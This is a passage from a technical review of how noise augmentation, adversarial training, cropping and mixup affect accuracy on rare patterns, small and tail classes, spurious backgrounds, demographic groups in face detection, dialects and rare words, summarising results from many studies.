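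In the one-dimensional example, the average of class A is −1.9 and that of B is 2, so a classifier that compares averages assigns the point 3 to B. It would do so even if A had 24% of all the data at 3 and 26% at −2, because A's average would still be only 0.4. The rule can therefore misclassify a pattern far from its class average, whether or not the pattern is rare. The experiments measured accuracy on whole test sets, so this effect has not yet been tested on rare patterns in images. Few developers would train on images noisy enough to produce this rule, but the result shows that stronger noise augmentation moves a classifier toward it.

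### Suppressing memorization directly

A more direct test is to suppress memorization and measure which classes lose accuracy. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) assigned a random label to every training image and added a second output to the network, trained to predict that label. Because a random label is unrelated to what an image shows, this output can succeed only if the network's internal features identify individual images. The researchers then penalized the rest of the network whenever this output succeeded.

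They tried this on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet whose training classes vary widely in size. With a strong penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes sometimes improved. Other results suggest that memorization matters most when data are scarce. On the full ImageNet, the best setting of the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. It did not help on small parts of ImageNet, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. The penalty also did not improve test accuracy in the one text experiment, which used RoBERTa to sort questions by topic.

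The result for small classes fits the argument, but the penalty is not a form of robust training. On the full ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 25.1% to 26.2%, no more than it raised accuracy on clean images, so the robustness gap did not shrink. The random-label measure had almost no correlation with Feldman and Zhang's score on CIFAR-100 (0.08), so the two measure different things. When a class has only a few images, the features that identify the class are nearly the same as those that identify single images. The penalty may therefore have blocked ordinary learning of small classes as well as memorization.

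Suppressing memorization can also help, because some memorized examples are mistakes. Feldman and Zhang found that training images with high memorization scores were a mixture of atypical, unrecognizable and mislabelled ones. When Becker and colleagues added wrong labels to ImageNet, their penalty substantially improved test accuracy. The network fitted fewer of the wrong labels, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. Wrong labels can be separated from correct ones in this way when each pattern has many good examples, but not when a pattern has only one example, because there are no similar examples to compare its label with.

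For the same reason, the number of training examples that a robust model skips does not measure harm. A developer could have people check the labels of a sample of the skipped examples. If most of those labels are wrong, skipping the examples makes the model better.

### Rare features in new combinations

Skipping a rare example lowers accuracy on inputs that resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that it can also lower accuracy on inputs unlike any training example. They analyse a linear model in which each input contains a few features from a very large set of mostly rare features. If most inputs contain at most one rare feature, the model can often learn that feature's weight from a single example. It can then add up several such weights for an input that combines features it has never seen together. For example,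 100 features that each appeared once can form 4,950 pairs, all of them new.

They trained neural networks to predict the sum of three handwritten symbols. Some symbols appeared only once in training. Networks that read each symbol separately and then combined the results could predict sums that included two of these rare symbols, as long as they had memorized the training data. Networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights did much worse.

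Noise augmentation imposes a penalty of this kind on a linear model. By Bishop's result, adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the inputs is the same as adding $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$ to the average squared error. Suppose that each of $n$ training inputs contains exactly one feature, with a value of 1. A feature that appears $m$ times then gets the share

$$\frac{m}{m+n\sigma^2}$$

of its true weight. With 1,000 examples and $\sigma=0.1$, a feature seen 500 times keeps 98% of its weight, one seen ten times keeps 50%, and one seen once keeps 9%. A prediction that depends on two features seen once would be almost entirely wrong, although the error on common inputs would hardly change.

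Robust training suppresses what this model learned from a single example because the model is linear. A more flexible model could ignore noise of 0.1 and still respond fully to a feature value of 1. Neural networks are flexible enough to do this, though they may not learn to.

### Why mild noise need not cost much

In high-dimensional data such as images, mild noise is usually well below the level at which giving up a rare pattern becomes the best choice. Suppose a rare CIFAR-10 image is 5 units from the nearest common pattern of another class, and that this pattern is 5,000 times as common. By the formula from the one-dimensional example, the limit is $\sigma=1.21$, about 12 times the noise of 0.1 often used in training. Noise of 0.1 moves the image by about 5.5 units in total, but almost all of that movement is perpendicular to the line between the image and the common pattern. Along that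 line, the standard deviation is still only 0.1.

Some rare patterns can tolerate much less noise before a classifier confuses them with other patterns. Two bird species may differ only in a stripe above the eye, so the distance between their images is small. Blur can remove the stripe, and then no classifier could tell the species apart. Images of the same pattern also vary naturally, which makes the boundary between patterns less clear even before any noise is added.

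If a model loses a rare pattern under mild noise that leaves it recognizable, the likely cause is the network, the amount of data or the training procedure. The developer can look for settings that keep the pattern without giving up robustness. If the noise is strong enough to make the pattern look like a common one, the model loses it because of the training objective, and the developer has to decide how much accuracy on common inputs to give up to keep the rare pattern.

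## Measured effects on small classes and groups in images

In image experiments, adversarial training has reduced accuracy on the weakest class by more than twice as much as on the average class, and has also hurt tail classes most. The studies below mostly test adversarial training or cropping and blending training images, so plain noise augmentation may not cause the harm they report.

### Gaps between classes of equal size

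Some classes can lose more accuracy than others even when none of them is rare. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class, and scored each class separately. The worst-class figures in the last two rows are approximate because they come from rounded differences from the average.

| Training and test images | Average accuracy | Worst class |
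|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 92.9% | 84% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 78.9% | about 49% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 48.8% | below 19% |

The worst class was usually cats. Assuming cats were the worst class in every row, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 35 points on cats and about 12 points on the other nine classes.

Xu, Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021). Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 93% of clean car images and 65% of clean cat images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 67% on cars and 17% on cats.

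Which classes are weak depends more on the data than on the network. Benz and colleagues compared how far each class lay above or below the average in different networks, using a similarity score that is 1 when the patterns match exactly. Ordinarily trained networks of different designs scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, and changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Most errors on cats and dogs came from confusing the two. On CIFAR-100, the networks often confused classes of people with each other but rarely with reptiles.

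Robust training can reduce accuracy more for one class than for another, even when both are equally common. Suppose that a network reduces each image to one number. Values for class A centre on −4 with a standard deviation of 1, and those for class B centre on 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The best single threshold misclassifies 0.2% of A and 0.5% of B. Now suppose that robust training stops the network from using fine details that an attacker could change, which moves the centres to −2 and 2. The best threshold then misclassifies 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B, so the error rate rises more for the more varied class. Xu, Liu and colleagues analysed a related two-class model and also found that adversarial training widened the gap between the classes' error rates.

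A rare class may therefore lose accuracy for reasons other than its rarity. A developer who sees accuracy fall on wolves, for instance, should check whether the model now misclassifies them as dogs before collecting more wolf pictures.

Mohapatra and colleagues found that networks trained on Gaussian noise for randomized smoothing also did much worse on cats than on cars. But the networks' scores also reflect voting over noisy copies of each image, so they don't isolate the effect of training on noise.

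### Different corruptions hurt different classes

The class a network recognizes least well under attack may not be the one it recognizes least well in ordinary noise. When Benz and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10 images, it did worst on cats under attack but worst on dogs under most natural corruptions, especially frost and pixelation. A team using attacks to find the weakest class would therefore have misidentified it for most of these corruptions.

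Under Gaussian noise, the network scored far higher on frogs than on any other class. But it also labelled many noisy images of other things "frog", so the high score did not mean it had become good at recognizing frogs. A network that labelled every image "frog" would score 100% on frogs and 0% on every other class. Reports of accuracy by class should therefore also give the number of images from other classes that the model wrongly assigned to each class.

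The network in this test had 93.7% clean accuracy, which suggests ordinary training. The results show which classes lose accuracy under noise, but not whether robust training would raise or lower accuracy on those classes.

### Classes that lose from cropping and blending

Ordinary augmentation can also lower accuracy on some classes while raising the average. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found, for example, that training with random crops lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet's "barn spider" class from 68% to 46%. They saw similar losses with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't alter the images.

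This happens partly because the same strength of augmentation can preserve the label in some classes and destroy it in others. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, trained networks on cropped and enlarged photographs of clothing, then tested them on whole ones. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crops removed 10% of the height and width, and was close to zero when they removed 43%, leaving about a third of the area. Accuracy on sandals was still rising at 10% and peaked at 99.4% when the crops removed 36%. Evidently a sandal is still recognizable from a piece of it, while a piece of a coat could also belong to a shirt. The stronger crops therefore fit the definition of input noise for sandals but not for coats.

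Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, also affects classes unevenly. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) used it to train several networks on CIFAR-100 in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*. With mixup, the largest network's average clean accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.4%, but its accuracy fell on 24 of the 100 classes. Beetles gained 7.3 points, while dolphins lost 6.7. These figures are averages over at least five training runs, but each class has only 100 test images, so some of the smaller declines may be chance.

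The losses shrank when Lee and colleagues left a random 40% of the training images unblended. The number of classes that got worse fell to 18, their average loss fell from 2.2 to 1.5 points, and average accuracy rose slightly to 80.7%. As with Gaussian noise, mixing altered and unaltered images worked better than altering all of them.

### How much of the loss comes from the labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that imperfect labels exaggerated the losses from cropping. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many show several objects or fit more than one class. The researchers rescored their networks with reassessed labels, for which people had checked the validation images and accepted every label that fitted.

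Researchers trained ResNet-50 with random crops of different strengths. The strongest setting, also the usual one, allows crops as small as 8% of the image's area. In the 50 classes whose accuracy fell most under the original labels, this setting lowered average accuracy by about 5 points with those labels, but by only 1 point with the reassessed labels. Using the reassessed labels also reduced the number of classes that lost more than 4 points from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11 points. Earlier work had reported losses of up to 20 points.

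Accuracy on the barn spider fell from 63% with mild cropping to 47% with the strongest when scored by the original labels. This loss disappeared with the reassessed labels, under which the strongest cropping gave the best result. For someone who needs to identify spiders, this doesn't show that strong cropping is harmless, because a scoring rule that accepts two species for one photograph also counts a real confusion between them as correct.

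The estimates of lost accuracy may still be slightly too high, because Kirichenko and colleagues compared each class's accuracy under the strongest cropping with its best accuracy at any strength, and which result is best depends partly on chance. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

They also sorted the confusions behind the losses into four types, leaving out animals because animal labels are especially unreliable.

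| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct classes | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically identical classes | 16% | "sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated classes | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Only the third type is purely a labelling problem. Better labels removed four fifths of the average loss, while more than half of the confusions involved distinct classes. These findings are compatible because the second figure is a share of confusion types, not of misclassified images, and covers a different selection of classes.

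Kirichenko and colleagues also found some evidence on scarce data. In ImageNet, 104 of the 1,000 classes have fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of those 104 were among the classes most affected by strong cropping. The most affected classes number at most 100, or 10% of the total, so small classes seem to be overrepresented among them. The comparison is rough, however, because it leaves out animals.

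### Changing the augmentation for some classes

A class can lose accuracy because of how the developer augments another class. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network then learns to answer "car" for pictures of wheels. Turning off cropping for the wheel class doesn't help, because the misleading examples come from the car class.

The table shows how this affects clean accuracy on ImageNet, measured with the original labels. The third row uses the earlier remedy of Balestriero and colleagues, which removes cropping from the classes that lose accuracy. In the fourth row, Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened cropping for the 50 classes whose false positives increased most under strong cropping.

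| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Weaker for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Compared with strong cropping, the last method classifies about 60 more of the affected classes' 2,500 validation images correctly, but about 114 fewer of the other 47,500. Accuracy becomes more even across classes but slightly lower overall. The affected classes still do better when cropping is mild for every class, although this lowers average accuracy by two points.

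The same reasoning should apply to noise, though none of these experiments tested it. If heavy blur makes training images of wolves look like dogs, weakening the blur on the dog class alone would leave those misleading wolf images in the training set.

### Tail classes under adversarial training

Adversarial training hurts tail classes more than common ones. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) removed images from CIFAR-10 until the largest class had 50 times as many training images as the smallest (5,000 versus 100, if the largest kept all its images). Adversarial training lowered average accuracy on clean images from 77.2% to 62.3%, with the greatest loss in the tail classes, and raised accuracy under a strong combination of attacks from zero to 28.2%.

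The loss also seems to grow as the classes become more unequal. The next table compares these results with those from *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which trained a smaller network in the ordinary way. Both columns give average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Largest class relative to smallest | Ordinary training, smaller network | Adversarial training, larger network |
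|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 86.3% | 79.5% |
| 50 times | 74.8% | 62.3% |
| 100 times | 70.3% | 56.7% |

The difference between the columns widens from about 7 points to nearly 14. With ordinary training, the larger network did somewhat better than the smaller one, at least at a ratio of 50, so adversarial training probably lowers performance more than the table shows.

A dataset with tail classes is usually smaller as well as unbalanced. To separate the effects of size and imbalance, Wu and colleagues trained another network on a dataset of the same reduced size but with classes of equal size. Its accuracy was lower in every class than with the full dataset, but it didn't fall steeply towards the tail. For the largest classes, training on the unbalanced dataset gave better resistance to attacks than training on a balanced one. Much of the harm to tail classes therefore comes from the network's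 tendency to choose common classes when it is unsure.

If that is right, correcting the tendency should recover much of the loss without new training. One correction subtracts $\tau\log n_i$ from the network's score for class $i$, where $n_i$ is the number of training images in the class and $\tau$ sets the strength. Suppose a network gives a tail class with 100 images a probability of 5% and a common class with 5,000 images a probability of 95%. With $\tau=1$, the correction multiplies the tail class's odds by 50, raising its probability to about 72%.

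When Wu and colleagues applied this correction to their adversarially trained network, average clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.3%, and accuracy under attack from 28.2% to 30.5%. The network must already have learned features that could identify many of the images it misclassified. This fits the finding of Yang, Zhang and colleagues that models trained on data with small classes often learn adequate features but weight them badly.

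Ordinary training also benefits from rebalancing, so the three-point difference after this correction understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, the best rebalancing method raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 74.8% to 85.7% at the same ratio of 50. That leaves a gap of about 11 points, again between different networks.

Some corrections also raise accuracy under one attack without making the model more robust. Scaling each class's weights by its size raised accuracy under a standard attack from 29.3% to 39.1%, but only because the scaling disrupted that attack's search. Under the stronger combination of attacks, accuracy stayed at 28.2%.

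### Noise and tail classes

Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18 in the ordinary way on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 200 times the size of its smallest. The network classified nearly all its training images correctly, in rare classes as well as common ones. As a form of noise, the researchers then shifted the network's internal features for those images step by step in the direction in which they varied least. Accuracy fell earlier and faster on rare classes than on common ones. When the classes were equal in size, the full shift lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on average.

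The experiment suggests that the network's decision boundaries lie close to its tail classes, even where it fits every training example. But the experiment changed no images, so it did not test input noise, and it did not include new images or a robustly trained network. Grain or blur moves features in many directions at once and may affect the classes differently.

Noise in training can also help tail classes. In a second experiment, the researchers added random noise along the same direction during training, but only to the features of tail classes. The next table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, for the smallest and largest networks they compared. Common classes have more than 100 training images, and tail classes have fewer than 20.

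| Network | Common classes | Tail classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 | 59.7% → 60.0% | 5.7% → 8.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 69.6% → 69.9% | 15.6% → 17.1% |

These gains are consistent with the earlier one-dimensional example, where noise on every input pushed the boundary towards the rare cluster, but noise on the rare cluster alone would push it away.

OPeN, which gives tail classes extra training images made of random noise, raised average clean accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 by 0.3 to 0.5 points in the same comparison. Both methods differ from plain noise augmentation, which treats all classes alike, but their results show that training noise doesn't in itself harm tail classes and that it matters which classes receive it.

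### Why robust models may rely on backgrounds

A model that relies on the background can easily misclassify a rare combination, such as a cow on a beach. Researchers call the background a spurious feature because it appears with the class in training but isn't part of what defines it. The animal's own features are the core features.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make models rely more on spurious features. Their theory uses a linear model with weights $\theta$. If $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ limits the attacker's change, the output can move by at most

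$$\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small $\|\theta\|_q$. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in training. A model can put all its weight on the core feature, $(1,0)$, or divide it equally between the two, $(0.5,0.5)$. Both models give the same outputs on clean training inputs, but an attacker can change those outputs by different amounts.

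| Limit on the attack | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Total change ($p=1$) | $\varepsilon$ | $0.5\,\varepsilon$ |
| Straight-line distance ($p=2$) | $\varepsilon$ | $0.71\,\varepsilon$ |
| Change in each feature ($p=\infty$) | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Under the first two limits, the model gains by using both features because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between them. Under the third, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so the model gains nothing from using the spurious feature unless its values are larger than the core feature's. If they are always twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on the spurious feature alone gives the right answers and halves the attacker's effect.

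Gaussian noise augmentation should have the same tendency in a linear model, since by Bishop's result it penalizes $\|\theta\|_2^2$. Suppose that both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the target equals the core feature. Without noise, the best weights are $(1,0)$. With noise of $\sigma=0.5$, they are about $(0.58,0.30)$. The model then predicts 0.88 if both features are 1, but 0.29 if the core feature is 1 and the spurious one is −1. The correct answer is 1 in both cases. With $\sigma=0.1$, the spurious weight is 0.04. In this example, strong noise greatly worsens predictions on inputs that break the correlation, while mild noise has little effect. Deep networks may behave differently.

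### Background tests on adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on unattacked images. Half had trained on attacks limited by their straight-line distance from the original image, and half on attacks limited by how much they changed each pixel value. Each half covered five sizes of limit.

One test used Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which 95% of the training birds have the expected background, such as a waterbird over water. The researchers trained only a new final layer for each network on these images. The accuracy gap between birds with expected and unexpected backgrounds was wider than in ordinary networks for all ten networks with a distance limit, and for six of the ten with a per-pixel limit.

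A second test replaced the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs with backgrounds from the same class or from random classes. Random backgrounds hurt nine of the ten distance-limited networks more than they hurt ordinary networks, but this was true of only five of the ten networks with a per-pixel limit. Random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with the largest distance limit, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

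The evidence is therefore strong for distance limits and weak for per-pixel limits. The gaps in both tests tended to grow with the radius. A developer who trains for natural noise would normally choose a small radius, as Kireev and colleagues found, so can expect smaller gaps.

Accuracy on ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark of corrupted photographs, would not have shown the problem, because it stayed at a nearly constant share of clean accuracy across the 20 adversarially trained networks and the ordinary ones. Blur and grain leave an object's usual background in place, so a model that relies on the background can still do well. But on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in people's homes from unusual angles, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower clean scores would predict.

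### When perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature

Adversarial perturbations can also have the opposite effect. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang analysed a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They trained it on clean data, perturbed the data to mislead it, and trained a second classifier on the result. They tested both on clean data in which the spurious feature was no longer related to the class.

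The outcome depended on how strong the correlation was in training and on how well each feature separated the classes. With a moderate correlation, perturbations limited in each feature raised accuracy across a wide range of conditions. With a strong correlation, they helped when the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious feature, and hurt when the reverse was true. Perturbations limited by distance gave no consistent benefit.

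For example, suppose that the core feature averages 3 in one class and −3 in the other, and the spurious feature averages 1 and −1. A perturbation that moves every feature by 0.5 towards the other class shrinks these averages to 2.5 and 0.5 in size. The core feature loses a sixth of its strength and the spurious feature loses half, so the second classifier relies less on the spurious feature. If the spurious feature had been stronger, the core feature would have lost the larger share. A perturbation with a distance limit moves the features with the largest weights most, so it doesn't weaken the weaker feature in this way.

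This agrees with the condition on feature size in Moayeri and colleagues' theory, and it could explain why their networks with per-pixel limits gave mixed results. However, Wang and colleagues used only artificial data, and they note that how well a feature separates the classes is hard to measure in real images. Developers can't yet use their conditions to predict the effect on a particular dataset. They have to test for it directly, for example with images of birds on unexpected backgrounds.

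### Faces in noisy photographs

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley, Wei and colleagues applied the natural corruptions from ImageNet-C to several collections of portraits and tested how well commercial and academic systems could still detect the faces. Corruption generally caused more errors on people who were older, looked masculine or had darker skin, and on photographs taken in dim light.

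Lighting and skin tone may matter partly because dark regions of a photograph often have less contrast, so the same amount of grain hides more of the face. That would not explain the differences by age or gender presentation. The groups with more errors aren't necessarily scarce in the training data, and outsiders can't check whether they are for commercial systems.

The comparison shows that noise affects groups unequally, but not how robust training would change the gap. Training could narrow it by helping most where noise does the most damage, or widen it if the training photographs contain few older or darker-skinned people. To find out, a developer would have to train the same detector with and without noise augmentation and compare its errors on each group, in both clean and corrupted photographs.

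## Measured effects on dialects, small languages and rare words

Training a language model on misspelled text often makes it better at dialects, at least those that differ from the standard language mainly in spelling. It could also make the model worse at rare names and words that look like misspellings of common ones, but there is little evidence that it does.

### Why a dialect spelling resembles a typo

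The standard German word for "sunny" is "sonnig", and the Swiss German word is "sunnig". Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, point out that a German version of BERT splits the first into "sonn" and "ig" and the second into "sun" and "nig". A dialect spelling changes the tokens in the same way as a typo, even though it is not a mistake. A model trained to handle misspellings of "sonnig" may therefore also handle "sunnig", even if its training data contained no Swiss German.

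This can't work when the dialect uses a different word. In the same data, German speakers ask for an "Alarm" and Swiss German speakers for a "Wecker", and no small change of letters turns one into the other.

### Tests on dialects and related languages

Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages by Injecting Character-Level Noise*, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to label each word's part of speech. They changed one letter in 15% of the training words, then tested the model on related varieties that were missing from its initial training. Accuracy rose for all six closely related pairs, including from 73.1% to 77.1% for German and Swiss German and from 72.4% to 79.2% for Finnish and Karelian. These figures are rough, since the Swiss German gain was 8.3 points instead of 4.0 in a second comparison. Results for distant pairs were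 mixed. Noise raised accuracy by 5 points from French to Karelian but lowered it by nearly 6 from German to Old French.

The gain came partly from tolerance of new spellings and partly from a change in how the models handled unfamiliar words. Models trained on clean German tended to label such words as names, adjectives or foreign words. Models trained with noise did this less and relied more on the surrounding words. This made them more likely to recognize the Swiss German article "d", which appeared in the German training data only as a French word.

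Srivastava and Chiang (2023) found much larger gains on an easier task, sorting requests to a digital assistant into 18 types. They trained German BERT on 10,000 standard German requests and four misspelled copies of each. The right-hand column below gives accuracy when every word in those copies had one wrong letter.

| Test language | Clean training | With misspelled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 98.2% | 99.0% |
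| Swiss German | 74.9% | 95.3% |
| South Tyrolean | 59.5% | 90.5% |
| Dutch | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| English | 78.0% | 77.5% |

Extra copies alone do not explain the improvement. With a single misspelled copy, accuracy on Swiss German was 71.2% when 25% of the copy's words had an error and 94.6% when every word did, after the same number of training steps.

The method failed on two other tasks. When Srivastava and Chiang trained a model to sort Romanian news by topic and tested it on Moldavian news, accuracy was 85.7% without noise and between 80.0% and 84.9% in the eight settings with noise. Noise also brought no consistent gain when a model trained on tweets from Spain classified the sentiment of tweets from Latin America. The unfamiliar tokens in these test sets were longer on average, which suggests new words rather than new spellings. But the tasks were also harder to solve from keywords,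 and the Spanish training set had only 1,126 tweets, so it is unclear which of these factors explains the results. Aepli and Sennrich found a gain of 1.4 points on Moldavian news when they used a multilingual model and added errors to only 10% of the words.

### Larger language models

A newer experiment shows that much of the apparent benefit can come from extra training rather than from noise. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on German, Italian and Arabic web text, using only clean text for one version and adding misspellings to about half of the documents for another. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations, using labelled examples only in the standard languages, and tested the classifiers on dialects.

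The table gives accuracy for request type, topic and sentiment. The other rows use the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections. The "request details" task is to find items such as the time in a request for an alarm.

| Dialect task | Original model | Extra clean text | Extra misspelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, request type | 61.1 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| German, request details | 14.7 | 16.1 | 18.7 |
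| German, names | 42.7 | 42.7 | 45.7 |
| Italian, request type | 70.4 | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| Italian, request details | 18.1 | 20.2 | 18.9 |
| Italian, names | 51.6 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| Arabic, topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| Arabic, sentiment | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Arabic, names | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.7 |

Training on misspelled text raised the scores by an average of 4.3 points over the original model, but training on clean text raised them by 2.8. The misspellings therefore added about 1.5 points. Most of that gain came from German, where they added an average of 3.8 points, compared with 0.7 in Italian and almost nothing in Arabic.

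Tokenization probably explains the Arabic result. Llama-2 already splits standard Arabic into 5.4 tokens per word, close to single letters, so dialect spellings can't break the words up much further. Tokenization does not explain why German gained more than Italian, since tokens per word rose more in the Italian dialects than in the German ones. The Italian dialects also differ more from their standard language in vocabulary, which letter noise does not address.

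*DialUp!* (2025) describes a way to generate artificial dialects by systematically replacing sounds, word endings and whole words. Srivastava and Chiang used its sound changes, which imitate real dialects more closely, in place of random letter errors, and the dialect scores were lower in eight of the nine settings.

They also repeated part of the experiment on Qwen2-7B. Training on misspelled text again gave the best dialect results overall, but the original model remained best at finding names in German and Arabic dialects. The researchers suggest that Qwen2's broader multilingual training had left less room for improvement, which could explain a small gain but not a drop below the original model. The model trained on extra clean text also scored below the original on these tasks, so the misspellings can't be the only cause.

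### Altered inflections and swapped words

Dialects also differ in grammar. Speakers of African American Vernacular English and Colloquial Singapore English often use different word endings from standard English. In *It's Morphin' Time!*, Tan and colleagues (2020) therefore changed the inflections of English words, for example from "goes" to "go", choosing changes that made question-answering and translation models fail. Fine-tuning the models on altered inflections for one pass made them considerably more resistant to such changes, without lowering their scores on unaltered text. But a program generated the test sentences, so the result doesn't show how well the models would handle text written by speakers of these dialects, whose vocabulary and word order also differ from standard English.

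Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, studied groups of people instead of dialects. They trained models to give the same answer when near-synonyms replace words in the text. One method calculates an upper limit on the model's loss over all allowed replacements and trains the model to lower that limit. Another applies randomized smoothing with random synonyms instead of random grain. They tested the models on classifying about 97,000 online comments as toxic or harmless and on identifying people's occupations from about 92,000 biographies.

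The fairness measure adds up how far each group's true positive rate, the share of positive cases the model finds, lies from the overall rate:

$$\sum_z\left|\mathrm{TPR}_z-\mathrm{TPR}\right|.$$

A second sum does the same for false positives, such as harmless comments that the model labels toxic. The comments were grouped by the gender or sexual orientation of the people they mentioned.

With the upper-limit method, a small network's sum for true positives on the comments fell from 0.311 to 0.179, and its sum for false positives fell from 0.197 to 0.005. Its ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones also fell, from 0.957 to 0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the biographies, the true-positive sum hardly changed (0.131 to 0.127), but the main score fell from 0.787 to 0.743. Adding pairs such as "he" and "she" to the allowed replacements lowered the sum for biographies to 0.104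 but made the results for comments less even than with synonyms alone. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that the results for comments became less even because the pairs did not cover sexual orientation or non-binary gender.

Like the robustness gap, this sum can shrink when a model gets worse. For example, if a model finds 80% of the toxic comments that mention one group and 60% of those that mention another, and its overall rate is 70%, each group differs from the overall rate by 0.1 and the sum is 0.2. If training lowers both groups' rates to 50%, the sum falls to zero. Judging whether a group gained therefore requires comparing its own rates before and after training.

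### Real typos in six languages

Noise can affect models differently across languages, even before any robust training. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected one-letter typos that Wikipedia editors had corrected and inserted them into test sentences in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish. They compared nine models fine-tuned on clean text.

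Typos usually lowered accuracy most in English. When multilingual BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another, typos lowered its accuracy by 10.6 points in English, 4.7 in Turkish and 3.0 in Hindi. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 5.3 points in English, 3.4 in Turkish and 5.1 in Hindi.

These figures overstate how well the models handle typos in Hindi, because typos affected only 9% of the words in Hindi but 14% in English. Relative to the share of words with typos, the largest model lost about one and a half times as much in Hindi as in English. The typos in English also damaged about twice as many verbs as the typos in German, Spanish or French did, and a wrong verb can easily change how two sentences relate. The number of typos doesn't fully explain the losses, though, since Turkish had slightly more typos than English but a smaller loss.

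In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking. They trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, and native speakers wrote noisy versions of simple questions. On the noisy versions, the models lost an average of 15% of their clean accuracy in English and 21% in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Zhao and colleagues also found a larger loss from typing errors in Bengali than in English. The ranking evidently depends on the typos, the task and the measure, so a developer can't assume that a result in English holds for a smaller language.

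### Rare names that look like misspellings

Noise training may teach a model to read a rare word as a damaged common one. Take the surname Beatty and the word "beauty", which differ by one letter, and a model that ignores capitals. Suppose that the training program alters a share $p$ of the words by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping one letter, with equal chances. To turn "beauty" into "beatty", it must choose replacement (1 in 4), the fourth of six letters (1 in 6) and the letter "t" (1 in 26). The chance is $p/624$. If "beauty" is $r$ times as common as the surname, misspellings of "beauty" outnumber unaltered mentions of Beatty when

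$$r>624\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For an ideal model to mistake the name for "beauty", "beauty" would have to be about 5,600 times as common as the name if 10% of the words had errors, or 624 times as common if half did. An ideal model trained on mild noise would therefore still recognize most such names.

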